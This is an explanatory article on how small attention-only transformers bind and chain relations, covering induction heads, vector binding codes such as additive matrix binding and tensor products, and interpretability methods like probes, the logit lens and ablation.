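# How transformers learn to compose relations: mechanisms in small attention-only models

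## What are attention-only transformers, and what does composing relations mean?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), passes it through a stack of layers and predicts the next token. Its attention layers move information between positions in the sequence, and its multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers then transform each position separately. An attention-only transformer has no MLP layers, so attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, do all the processing between input and output.

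Attention-only models are weak compared with full transformers, but researchers train them because people can follow what they compute, including how they combine relations. For example, to answer questions about the sentence "Alice lives in Paris, Bob lives in London", a network must represent internally who lives where. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) call this relational composition and argue that a catalogue of the concepts inside a network is incomplete without an account of it.

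### Tokens, embeddings and the residual stream

Each token in the model's vocabulary has an embedding, a vector of numbers that the model learns in training. At every position the model starts from the embedding of the token there, often with a second vector added to mark the position. This running vector is the residual stream. Every attention head reads from it and adds its own output back in, and in an attention-only model nothing else changes it. The stream is therefore an exact sum, which Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, writes for a model with one layer of $H$ heads as

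$$x^{(1)} = x_{\text{embed}} + x_{\text{pos}} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{out}_h$$

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the vector into one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary, and the model predicts the token with the highest score. Many models also apply layer normalization, which rescales the stream before each read. Adhikari's models omit it. When a model does use it, theorists usually fold most of it into the neighbouring weights.

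### One attention head

A head has four learned matrices. Three of them turn the stream vectors $x$ into queries, keys and values:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The query at position $i$ describes what that position is after, and the key at position $j$ describes what position $j$ has to offer. Their dot product is the attention score. Most implementations divide it by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the two vectors, to keep the scores in a workable range. A softmax then turns the scores into weights:

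$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}$$

The weights are positive and sum to one. The sum stops at $i$ because a language model masks later positions so that it can't read the token it has to predict. Softmax exaggerates differences between scores. For example, scores of 4, 0 and 0 give weights of about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, so a head with one clear match reads almost entirely from that position.

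The head takes the weighted sum of the values, and its fourth matrix, $W_O$, maps the result back to the width of the stream. With all the heads of a layer included, the update is

$$x_i \;\leftarrow\; x_i + \sum_h W_O^h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_V^h x_j$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, observed that the four matrices act only in two pairs. The score before scaling is $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$, so queries and keys matter only through the product $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$. This product is the QK circuit, which determines which positions the head reads from. Values and outputs matter only through $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from those positions. The two circuits are separable. If one runs the model, saves all the attention weights, and runs it again with those weights frozen, the logits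 in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, because the softmax was the only nonlinear step.

In a one-layer model, we can also multiply each circuit out to a table over pairs of vocabulary tokens. With $W_E$ as the embedding matrix, $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$ gives how strongly each token attends to each other token, and $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ gives how much each token, once a head attends to it, raises or lowers every possible prediction. Each table has 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 64 for Adhikari's toy vocabulary of eight.

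Elhage and colleagues found a weakness in one-layer models by reading these tables. A head can learn that "keep … in" should continue with "mind" and "keep … at" with "bay". But the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies, depends only on the token the head reads from, here "keep", so the same head must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

### Composition between layers

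A head in the second layer reads a stream that already contains the outputs of the first. The earlier output can enter the later head by three routes, and each has its own matrix product:

| Kind | Where the earlier output enters | Product | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | the later head's query | $(W_{QK}^{(2)})^\top W_{OV}^{(1)}$ | what the reading position matches against |
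| K-composition | the later head's keys | $W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}$ | which queries a position matches |
| V-composition | the later head's values | $W_{OV}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}$ | what the later head moves |

V-composition is the simplest kind of composition. Two heads composed this way act like one "virtual" head that moves information twice, with attention pattern $A^{(2)}A^{(1)}$. Q- and K-composition change the second head's attention pattern, and no single head can replace the pair.

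Elhage and colleagues measured composition by comparing the size of each matrix product with the sizes of its factors. In their two-layer model, K-composition between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads stood out. They later found a bug in the measurement code. The corrected figure still shows this K-composition, but it shows more composition overall than they first reported, with two of the second-layer heads also composing with another first-layer head.

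(Composition in this sense concerns the wiring between heads. Relational composition concerns the content that the wiring handles, and a model may use any of the three routes for it.)

### The induction head

The connection that stood out builds an induction head, which completes repeated patterns. When a token appears again, the head predicts the token that followed it earlier, so after A B C A it predicts B.

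| Position | Token | Stream after layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | "A" |
| 2 | B | "B", "preceded by A" |
| 3 | C | "C", "preceded by B" |
| 4 | A | "A", "preceded by C" |

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. Its QK circuit depends only on position. Its OV circuit writes the earlier token's identity into the residual stream in a form that later heads can distinguish from the position's own token, which is why the last column can hold two entries.

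In the second layer, the induction head at position 4 forms its query from the token there, A. It forms its keys from the "preceded by" entries, which is the K-composition step. The query matches the key at position 2, so nearly all the attention goes there. The OV circuit then copies position 2's own token, B, to the output. This works, as Elhage and colleagues explain, because the keys come from tokens shifted one place back, so a query for A matches the position just after an earlier A.

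Induction heads work regardless of what A and B mean. Elhage and colleagues ran their model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, which was quite unlike its training data, and the induction heads still found the right positions. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) studies induction heads that match several preceding tokens at once. It shows that a two-layer attention-only circuit can also give weight to partial matches, with a weight that grows exponentially with the overlap. Trained models showed the attention patterns that this construction predicts.

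The first-layer half tends to form suddenly during training. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) trained a single softmax attention layer to copy the previous token, and the loss fell in one sharp drop at around 300 training sequences.

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes both the first circuit and a second one that produces the same behaviour. In the second, the first-layer head at position 4 attends to the earlier copy of the same token, at position 1, and retrieves its position. The second-layer head uses that position in its query to attend to the next token, at position 2. This is Q-composition, and it requires position information in the stream. Both circuits predict B, so a correct prediction doesn't show which one the model uses.

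### Binding and chaining

"Composing relations" covers two different abilities.

Binding means representing which items stand in which relation. For the sentence about Alice and Bob, a model has to represent who lives in which city, or lives_in(Alice, Paris) and lives_in(Bob, London) in the notation of the project write-up *Investigating Relational Composition*. An unordered collection of Alice, Bob, Paris and London isn't enough, because it would be the same if the two cities were swapped.

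Chaining means using the result of one relation as the starting point of the next. For example, the question "Who was the mother of the author of *Frankenstein*?" takes two steps, or hops. The first leads from the book to Mary Shelley, and the second from Mary Shelley to Mary Wollstonecraft. Mary Shelley is the bridge entity because the second hop starts from her, although she isn't named in the question. The facts may be in-weights, meaning the model stored them in its parameters during training, or in-context, meaning it reads them from the current input.

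A model could bind every fact in its input correctly and still fail to take a second hop, for instance because it has too few layers left after the first. It is harder to imagine a model composing facts from its input without binding them, since following "author of" from a book requires the model to have linked that book to its author.

An induction head does something close to binding, because it ties a token to whatever came after it. But it searches by a single token, and facts about Alice's home and Alice's job both begin with "Alice", so the model has to search by entity and relation together. *Investigating Relational Composition* uses a task designed around this requirement. The facts run entity, relation, answer, while the questions give the relation first and then the entity. A head that copied whatever followed the entity would therefore return the relation instead of the answer.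 *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, a workshop abstract from the same line of work, reports that a two-layer attention-only model learned the task perfectly.

### Feature vectors and sparse autoencoders

Relational composition is awkward for interpretability because of an assumption that much of the field works from. The linear representation hypothesis holds that an activation (the residual stream at some position, say) is a weighted sum of feature vectors:

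$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i v_i$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction that represents one concept, and $a_i$ measures how strongly that concept is present. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". Its representation should contain components for tennis, each player, an event in England and so on, and nearly all other coefficients should be zero. The number of features $m$ can exceed the number of dimensions, which is called superposition. If the directions are nearly orthogonal and few are active at once, the dot product $\langle x, v_i \rangle$ still approximately recovers $a_i$. These conditions matter because storing features as a sum does not guarantee that a linear readout can recover each one, as *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) points out.

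The linear representation hypothesis is false if it is meant to cover every feature in every network, and nearly impossible to refute if it is meant to cover only some features. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples to the first version, including days of the week, which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B (language models with MLPs) represent in a circle. Whether the hypothesis holds also depends on what one counts as a feature. The survey describes a GPT model trained on the board game Othello, where linear classifiers trained to tell black pieces from white ones scored 62–75%, while those trained to tell "mine" from "yours" reached 99%. Lee and colleagues would therefore state the hypothesis for one feature, in one model, at one place, on one dataset, which seems right.

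A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small, separate network that encodes an activation $x$ as a longer list of numbers $z$, most of them zero, and rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from $z$. Training minimizes a loss such as the one in *Latent Terms* (2026), $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$. The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second keeps few entries of $z$ active. Researchers then treat each entry, called a latent, as a candidate feature.

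Wattenberg and Viégas show that adding feature vectors can lose the relations between the things they represent. The sum of a "duck" vector and a "capybara" vector represents a scene with both animals, but not which is sitting on the other, because the sum is the same in either order. Other codes preserve order, for example by multiplying each vector by its own matrix before adding. But a list of active features may not show which code a model uses, or whether it uses one at all.

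### Why no MLPs, and why invented tasks

Without MLPs, one can write down every path from input to output. In a model with two layers of two heads each, if the attention weights are frozen, the logits are a sum of nine terms: one direct path from embedding to output, four paths through a single head, and four through a first-layer head followed by a second-layer one. Each term can be studied or removed separately. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to the stream, so the expansion cannot continue through it. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024), which studied a model with MLPs trained to find paths through trees, reports that heads could compose through the MLPs, which made the weight analysis intractable in the later layers. Elhage and colleagues also said they dropped MLPs partly because they had made much less progress in understanding them.

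Invented tasks help because the experimenter knows the right answer and the rule that produces it. Adhikari simplified a standard test in which the model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". With six names and a fixed template, there are only 60 possible inputs, so every training batch included all of them. A single head did no better than guessing between the two names, but a single layer with two heads solved the task perfectly. The residual stream adds the heads' outputs, which let Adhikari see roughly how they did it. One head writes roughly the right name plus the wrong name, and the other writes roughly the right name minus the wrong name, so the wrong name largely cancels.

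GPT-2 small, a language model that has MLPs and was trained on ordinary text, handles the same kind of sentence with a circuit of several successive stages of heads. Adhikari suspects that training on many tasks at once makes this circuit more complicated than it needs to be. If so, the small attention-only model shows a possible mechanism, but not whether larger models use it.

Attention-only transformers leave out MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, by Elhage and colleagues' count, and interact with many attention heads. Even induction, the textbook attention circuit, can depend on an MLP. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) examined a 12-layer language model whose previous-token head needs a constant vector in the residual stream to attend by position alone. The first MLP supplies that vector. The head's average attention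 to the previous token fell from 0.99 to 0.03 when they set that MLP's output to zero, and it rose back to 1.00 when they replaced the output with its average.

Some tasks divide more cleanly between attention and MLP layers. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer with a single MLP, placed after the second attention layer, on problems such as "c=1, b=17, a=42, b+19", with sums taken modulo 59. The attention layers look up each variable's number using a modified induction circuit, and the MLP does the addition. Linear classifiers could read the answer from the activations after the MLP but not before it.

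## How could a single vector record who stands in which relation to whom?

A plain sum of word vectors doesn't record who did what to whom. If a network adds up one vector per word, "The smart girl saw the gray elephant" gets the same vector as "The smart elephant saw the gray girl". *Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences* (Gallant and Okaywe, 2013) gives this example and also shows that the sum still carries information about which words are in it. Gallant and Okaywe gave each word a random vector of ten entries, each +1 or −1, and added "smart" to "girl". The dot product of this sum with a word's own vector was 12 for "smart" and for "girl", and 4, −4 and −8 for three words that weren't in it. Longer vectors separate the words much better. With 1,000 entries and six words in the sum, the dot product is about 1,000 for a word that is present and about 0 for one that is absent, give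 or take about 75.

A sum of vectors works well for recording which items are present. It is harder to also record how those items are related without using a much larger vector.

### The Fodor–Pylyshyn challenge

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks, then called connectionist models, had no good way to record who stands in which relation to whom. They started from a property of thought they called systematicity: anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". We should expect this if thoughts have parts, since both thoughts use the same ones, but it is a coincidence if each thought is a single node in a network. Such a network would be like someone who learned English from a phrase book and could have memorized either sentence without the other.

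One answer is to build the role into the feature, so that the thought "John loves Mary" becomes the set {John-subject, loves, Mary-object}. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that Mary-object and Mary-subject are then two separate features with nothing in common except the spelling of their labels. They also pointed out that the set doesn't record which subject goes with which verb and object. If John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, the set is {John-subject, Bill-subject, loves, hates, Mary-object, Sally-object}, which is the same set as when John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. Finer features such as "subject-of-loving-Mary" would fix this, but a network would need roughly as many of them as there are sentences.

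Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement a symbolic computer, but they thought the explanation would then lie entirely in the symbols, with the network as mere hardware. *Connectionism and the language of thought* attributes this conclusion to a misunderstanding. For interpretability, this dispute matters less than the two technical objections, which are good tests for any proposed code. They test whether the representations of Mary in two different roles have anything in common, and whether two facts stay separate.

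### A matrix for each role

Wattenberg and Viégas sort most of the proposed codes into three classes, based on matrices, on tensors and on references between tokens. The matrix version, additive matrix binding, represents the ordered pair $(x, y)$ as

$$r = Ax + By$$

with a fixed matrix for each role. Swapping the items changes $r$ by $(A - B)(x - y)$, so the code records order only to the extent that the two matrices differ.

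The inner product $\langle r, Av_i \rangle$ tests whether feature $v_i$ is in the first role, and $\langle r, Bv_i \rangle$ tests whether it is in the second. This works well if the feature vectors are nearly orthogonal and $A$ and $B$ are random orthogonal matrices (rotations, roughly), because all the vectors $Av_i$ and $Bv_i$ are then nearly orthogonal too. Using two roles doubles the number of directions to tell apart in the same space, so the readings get noisier, and they would be noisier still for a list of ten items. A low-rank matrix, which maps most directions to zero, works only for the features whose length it preserves.

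The same idea extends to trees. A parent node with children $c_1$ and $c_2$ gets the vector $M_1c_1 + M_2c_2$, and applying the rule at each level gives every node its own product of matrices.

Additive matrix binding meets the first of the two objections. Mary as subject is $A$ times Mary and Mary as object is $B$ times Mary, so one fixed matrix turns either into the other. (A method that searches for features may still list her twice, as what Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features.) It fails the second. Leaving the verbs aside,

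$$(A\,\text{John} + B\,\text{Mary}) + (A\,\text{Bill} + B\,\text{Sally}) = (A\,\text{John} + B\,\text{Sally}) + (A\,\text{Bill} + B\,\text{Mary})$$

One vector can therefore hold only one pair reliably. A transformer can still store several pairs, because each token position has its own residual stream. For example, the model in *Investigating Relational Composition* stores each fact at the comma that follows it.

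The matrices matter only when the same item could fill either role. Entities and relations come from different vocabularies, so a plain sum of "Alice" and "lives in" is unambiguous.

### Multiplying the vectors

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, proposed units that each multiply one feature of a variable by one feature of its value. For two vectors this gives the outer product

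$$r = xy^\top$$

which is a grid with $x_iy_j$ in row $i$ and column $j$. Given one partner, multiplication returns the other, since $ry = xy^\top y = \|y\|^2 x$. Two facts stay apart as well. If the grid is the sum of John–Mary and Bill–Sally, and the vectors for Mary and Sally are orthogonal, multiplying by Mary returns John and nothing of Bill.

The outer product thus passes both tests, but it needs $n^2$ numbers. For vectors of length 512 a pair takes 262,144 numbers and a triple about 134 million. Gayler (2004), in *Vector Symbolic Architectures answer Jackendoff's challenges for cognitive neuroscience*, calls this thoroughly impractical. Vector symbolic architectures, the family of codes that Gayler named, squeeze the product back down to $n$ numbers. The best-known method is circular convolution,

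$$r_j = \sum_k x_k\, y_{j-k}$$

where the index wraps around at the ends. As *Should Semantic Vector Composition be Explicit?* (2021) explains, this amounts to summing the outer product along its diagonals.

Compression has two drawbacks. First, circular convolution gives the same result in either order, so each item has to be convolved with a vector for its role. Gallant and Okaywe write "Mary loves pizza" as (actor ∗ Mary) + (verb ∗ loves) + (object ∗ pizza). Second, reading is no longer exact. Undoing the convolution with "actor" returns Mary plus noise from the other two pairs, so a cleanup step then looks for the nearest known vector. *Recursive Binding on a Budget* (2026) sets out this trade-off in equations. Convolution with a fixed role vector is equivalent to multiplication by a fixed matrix, so this version is additive matrix binding again, and two "loves" facts in one sum would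 get mixed up as before.

For vectors of zeros and ones there is a neater method, which combines addition modulo 2 with a fixed permutation $P$ of the entries:

$$r = x \oplus P(y)$$

Let $x = 0111$ and $y = 1010$, and let $P$ move every entry one place to the right, with the last one wrapping to the front. Then $P(y) = 0101$ and $r = x \oplus P(y) = 0010$, while the reverse order gives $y \oplus P(x) = 0001$. Given $x$, we can recover $y$ by computing $r \oplus x = 0101$ and undoing the shift to get $1010$. Without the permutation, both orders would give the same result, and binding an item to itself would give all zeros. Recovering either item requires knowing the other, and Wattenberg and Viégas note that the vectors must be extremely long in practice.

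### Pointing to another token

A transformer doesn't have to put both items in one vector. It can leave each at its own position and store a reference. A pointer adds the other token's position vector $p_j$, passed through a matrix for the relation:

$$r = t_i + A_r\, p_j$$

The inner product $\langle r, A_r p_j \rangle$ recovers the position $j$ of the other item. Position is the only information $r$ contains about that item until a further attention step, which is needed to fetch whatever is at $j$.

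A shared identifier works like a key that links two tables in a database. Two tokens belong together if

$$A_{\text{id}}\, t_1 \approx A_{\text{id}}\, t_2$$

for some low-rank matrix $A_{\text{id}}$, and there is some evidence for this in language models. The identifiers can be arbitrary as long as different ones are far apart, so a probe or an SAE may find no pattern in them. Similarity is also symmetric. An identifier can link Alice to Paris, where it is obvious which one is the city, but for "Alice loves Bob" something else has to mark who loves whom.

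Wattenberg and Viégas list two more codes that compare tokens. In linear relational embedding, a relation holds when $t_i \approx At_j + b$, with $A$ and $b$ fixed for that relation. In BERT, a language model with MLPs, after a fixed linear map is applied to the word vectors, the squared distance between two of them roughly equals the number of steps between the words in the sentence's parse tree.

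### Giving one item more weight

The three classes don't cover everything, as Wattenberg and Viégas say themselves. One simple option outside them is a relative-magnitude code:

$$r = \alpha x + \beta y, \qquad \alpha > \beta > 0$$

Formally, this is additive matrix binding with $A = \alpha I$ and $B = \beta I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. But $Av_i$ and $Bv_i$ point in the same direction, so there is no separate direction for "Mary as object". Recovering the roles therefore requires comparing magnitudes. *Order by Scale* reports a code of this kind in an attention-only transformer.

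Earlier work found something similar in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time into a single state vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens. The two smallest, with states of 48 and 64 numbers, got 95% and 97% of sequences exactly right. They first looked for a separate linear subspace for each position by swapping candidate subspaces between runs and checking whether the right tokens changed. The swaps never worked in the two smallest networks, but they worked 91% of the time with 512 numbers in the state and every time with 1,024.

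They then tried a different edit. To replace token $a$ with token $b$ at position $j$, they added $s_j(e_b - e_a)$, where $e_a$ and $e_b$ are learned vectors for the tokens and $s_j$ is a size that depends only on the position. This succeeded 83% and 87% of the time in the small networks. Each position has its own order of magnitude, and Csordás and colleagues call the result an onion, because one has to peel off the layers in turn. The scaled edit also worked about 95% of the time in the two largest networks, so the failure of the subspace swap is the more telling half of the evidence. (The search method wasn't at fault, since it did find subspaces in a control network of the same small size.)

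The onion code uses absolute sizes, with a fixed scale for each position, whereas a relative-magnitude code uses only the sizes of the two items relative to each other.

### One pair in three codes

Let Alice be $(1, 0, 0)$ and Bob be $(0, 1, 0)$. For additive matrix binding, let $A$ leave vectors unchanged and let $B$ shift every entry one place to the right, moving the last entry to the front. Then $B$ times Alice is $(0, 1, 0)$ and $B$ times Bob is $(0, 0, 1)$. The unequal weights are 0.7 and 0.3.

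| Code | Alice first, Bob second | Bob first, Alice second |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Additive matrix binding | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 2, 0) |
| Outer product | 3 × 3 grid, 1 in row 1, column 2 | 3 × 3 grid, 1 in row 2, column 1 |
| Unequal weights | (0.7, 0.3, 0) | (0.3, 0.7, 0) |

In additive matrix binding, $(1, 0, 1)$ gives first-role readings of 1 for Alice and 0 for Bob, and second-role readings of 0 for Alice and 1 for Bob. The reverse order also decodes correctly, although the readings that should be 1 are 2. This is an effect of crowding, since four combinations of item and role share three dimensions, and "Bob first" and "Alice second" have the same direction. The pair (Alice, Alice) would be encoded as $(1, 1, 0)$, which leaves Alice and Bob tied for the first role.

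Multiplying the first outer-product grid by Bob gives $(1, 0, 0)$, which is Alice. Multiplying the second grid by Bob gives zero, because nobody comes before Bob in that pair. Circular convolution would compress both grids to the same vector, $(0, 1, 0)$, and lose the order.

A single vector can record order by giving the two names unequal weights. For example, readings of 0.7 for Alice and 0.3 for Bob mean that Alice is first. A list of only the active features would be {Alice, Bob} in both orders.

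Unequal weights are simple, but they depend on every item's vector having a consistent length. Suppose Alice's vector is only 40% as long as usual. The weighted sum becomes $(0.28, 0.3, 0)$, so Bob appears to be first. Additive matrix binding gives $(0.4, 0, 1)$, which still decodes correctly.

### What an attention head can write

A head adds $W_{OV}$ times a weighted sum of the vectors it reads, so some of these codes are easy for it to write and others are very awkward.

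If one head attends to $x$ and another to $y$, together they add

$$W_{OV}^{1}x + W_{OV}^{2}y$$

to the stream, which is additive matrix binding with the two OV matrices as $A$ and $B$. A single head is enough if $y$ is already at the current position, because the stream then holds $y + W_{OV}x$. Wattenberg and Viégas caution that the match with the textbook code isn't exact. Each head's matrix has low rank, layer normalization adds a nonlinearity, and nothing guarantees that two learned matrices are nearly orthogonal to each other or far from the identity.

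If a single head fetches both items, it adds $W_{OV}(\alpha x + \beta y)$. Both items pass through the same matrix, so only their attention weights, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, distinguish them. Position vectors don't help when the weights are equal, because (Alice + position 1) + (Bob + position 2) is the same sum as (Bob + position 1) + (Alice + position 2).

A head can also write a pointer, since it can copy a position vector as easily as a word. Two tokens could get a shared identifier by attending to the same earlier token and copying the same vector from it, and a later QK circuit could compare the copies.

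Outer products and binary binding require multiplying the entries of $x$ by the entries of $y$. Attention multiplies tokens together, but only to get a score, a single number that scales a whole value vector. An attention-only model has no units like Smolensky's that multiply entries pair by pair and output the results. Wattenberg and Viégas cite mixed evidence from other networks: a largely negative search for such codes in CLIP, a model that matches images to text, and some signs of tensor-like structure in recurrent networks.

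Attention can, however, read as if from an outer product. With query $q$, keys $k_j$ and values $v_j$, a head without its softmax would compute

$$\sum_j v_j\,(k_j \cdot q) = \Big(\sum_j v_j k_j^\top\Big)\, q$$

The right-hand side is Smolensky's readout from a grid of stored pairs, although the model keeps each key and value at its own position instead of building the grid. *Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2025) develops this view, treating keys as roles, values as the items that fill them, and attention as "soft unbinding". The comparison holds best when the keys are nearly orthogonal and each query attends to few positions. The paper's argument is conceptual, so it is more useful as a source of hypotheses than as evidence about trained models.

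### What an experiment would see

Researchers often start with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict a variable from activations. They can then edit the activation and check whether the model's answer changes as predicted. For example, if Alice is related to Bob, they might edit the activation to put Carol in Alice's place.

| Code | What a linear probe can read | Edit that replaces Alice with Carol |
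|---|---|---|
| Additive matrix binding | Both items, whoever the partner is | Add $A(\text{Carol} - \text{Alice})$ |
| Outer product or binary binding | At best, items with partners seen in the probe's training | Add a vector that differs for each partner |
| Pointer | The partner's position, but not its identity | Point to Carol's position instead |
| Shared identifier | Possibly nothing | Give Carol the identifier that Alice shares with Bob |
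| Unequal weights | The first item, but not reliably the second | Add $\alpha(\text{Carol} - \text{Alice})$ for first place, $\beta(\text{Carol} - \text{Alice})$ for second |

In the entry for unequal weights, both items are present in the sum, but no linear classifier can name the second one for every pair if the weights are fixed and there are at least three possible items. The second item's reading lies between that of the first item and those of the absent items, so a linear readout that favours high readings picks the first item, and one that favours low readings picks an absent one. Finding the second item requires identifying the first, subtracting it and looking at what is left.

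Another test asks whether the vector for a pair is a sum of parts. The experimenter averages the activations for each pair $(x, y)$ and fits

$$r(x, y) \approx \mu + u_x + v_y$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, and $u_x$ and $v_y$ are one vector for each item in each role. *Investigating Relational Composition* uses this fit for entities and relations. With 100 entities and ten relations, 110 vectors and a mean have to account for 1,000 pairs. If the model had instead learned an unrelated, orthogonal vector for every pair, the fit would explain only about 11% of the variance between pairs. An outer product of orthogonal vectors would do equally badly.

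Additive matrix binding and unequal weights both pass this test perfectly, because both are sums. Comparing the two vectors fitted for the same item, $u_{\text{Alice}}$ and $v_{\text{Alice}}$, distinguishes them. The vectors point in different directions under additive matrix binding, whereas under unequal weights they point in the same direction and one is longer.

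## How do researchers work out which mechanism a trained model uses?

Two different circuits can produce induction, so correct answers don't show which one a model uses. Researchers have a range of tools for looking inside, and each of them can mislead. To compare them, take an invented lookup task. Each input lists some colours, each followed by a digit, and then repeats one of the colours. The model has to predict the digit that followed that colour, which is 7 here:

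| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | red | 4 | blue | 7 | green | 2 | blue |

Suppose a two-layer attention-only model has two heads in the first layer and one, the lookup head, in the second. If it gets every answer right, it could be using either of the two induction circuits.

The label route uses a previous-token head to label each digit with the colour before it, and the lookup head then matches "blue" to the label at position 4. The position route uses a duplicate-token head to fetch the position of the earlier "blue", which is 3, and the lookup head then attends to position 4.

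### Attention patterns

Researchers can start by plotting the attention weights. Suppose the plots show one first-layer head attending from each digit to the colour before it, the other attending from position 7 to position 3, and the lookup head attending from position 7 to position 4. This establishes where each head reads from, but not what it copies or whether a later head uses the result, so both routes are still possible.

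*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers changed attention patterns drastically and got the same predictions. It also describes a study in which heads that attended strongly to adjacent tokens were among the least important when researchers removed them. An attention pattern can therefore be plausible to people without being faithful to what the model does.

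### The logit lens and eigenvalues

The logit lens multiplies an intermediate vector by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, as if the model ended there. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, apply it both to the residual stream and to the values that heads copy. For a last-layer head in an attention-only model without layer normalization, the lens gives exactly what the head adds to each logit. If the lookup head's output at position 7 favours the digit 7, this head supplies the answer, but both routes would produce that result, so it doesn't show which one the model uses.

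The lens is less useful for the first layer. The label "blue" at position 4 is there for the lookup head to match, and it may lie in directions that $W_U$ ignores, so the label can be present even if the lens doesn't show it. Adhikari also warns that the method isn't foolproof, because one head's output aligned best with the expected direction but also had components along two others.

Eigenvalues summarize a head's weights without running the model. If $Mv = \lambda v$ for the OV table $M = W_U W_{OV} W_E$, then $v$ is a combination of tokens that raises its own scores when $\lambda$ is positive and lowers them when $\lambda$ is negative. The usual summary is

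$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

which is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive, −1 if all are negative and near 0 for a random matrix. By their eigenvalues, Elhage and colleagues counted 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model as copying heads. They also cautioned that positive eigenvalues don't prove copying. For example, the matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

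has eigenvalues 1 and 2, so it gets a perfect score of 1. But its first column shows that attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1 and raises the other's by 3.

To check for the label route, researchers can compute $W_E^\top W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)} W_E$, which combines the lookup head's QK circuit with the previous-token head's OV circuit. Large diagonal entries would mean that "blue" at the end of the list matches the label "blue". The weights could then carry out the label route, but they might also be able to carry out the position route.

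### Probes and fitted formulas

Suppose a linear probe reads the colour label from position 4 with perfect accuracy. The label route requires this, but the previous-token head would leave the same label there even if the lookup head ignored it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a network with three hidden units in which the problem is plain:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

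A probe can read $x$ perfectly from $h_1$ even when $h_1$ has no effect on the output. Researchers can test for an effect by editing $h_1$ and checking whether the output changes. A failed probe isn't conclusive either. For example, when a code gives its items unequal weights, a probe can miss the second item even though it is encoded.

Fitting a sum of parts is more specific than using a probe. At position 4 the sum would be $\hat r = \mu + u_{\text{digit}} + v_{\text{colour}}$, and researchers report the share of variance that it explains:

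$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \|r - \hat r\|^2}{\sum \|r - \mu\|^2}$$

A high $R^2$ can be misleading because a component's variance doesn't measure how much the model relies on it. If digits account for 95% of the variance and colours for 3%, a formula without colours has an $R^2$ of 0.95 even though it omits the label.

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) therefore followed the fit with two interventions. They fitted sums of this kind to the outputs of attention heads in GPT-2 small, which has MLPs. They then replaced each activation with $\hat r$ to test whether the fitted part was sufficient for the task. To test whether it was necessary, they replaced each activation with $\mu + (r - \hat r)$, which deletes the fitted part and keeps the remainder. In the invented model, the digits-only formula would fail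 the sufficiency test if the answer depended on the labels.

### Removing heads

Researchers usually ablate, or remove, a head by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs. The average is often safer because later heads may rely on a constant part of the output, which zeroing would remove. Similarly, the previous-token head studied by Fittschen and colleagues relied on a constant vector from an MLP.

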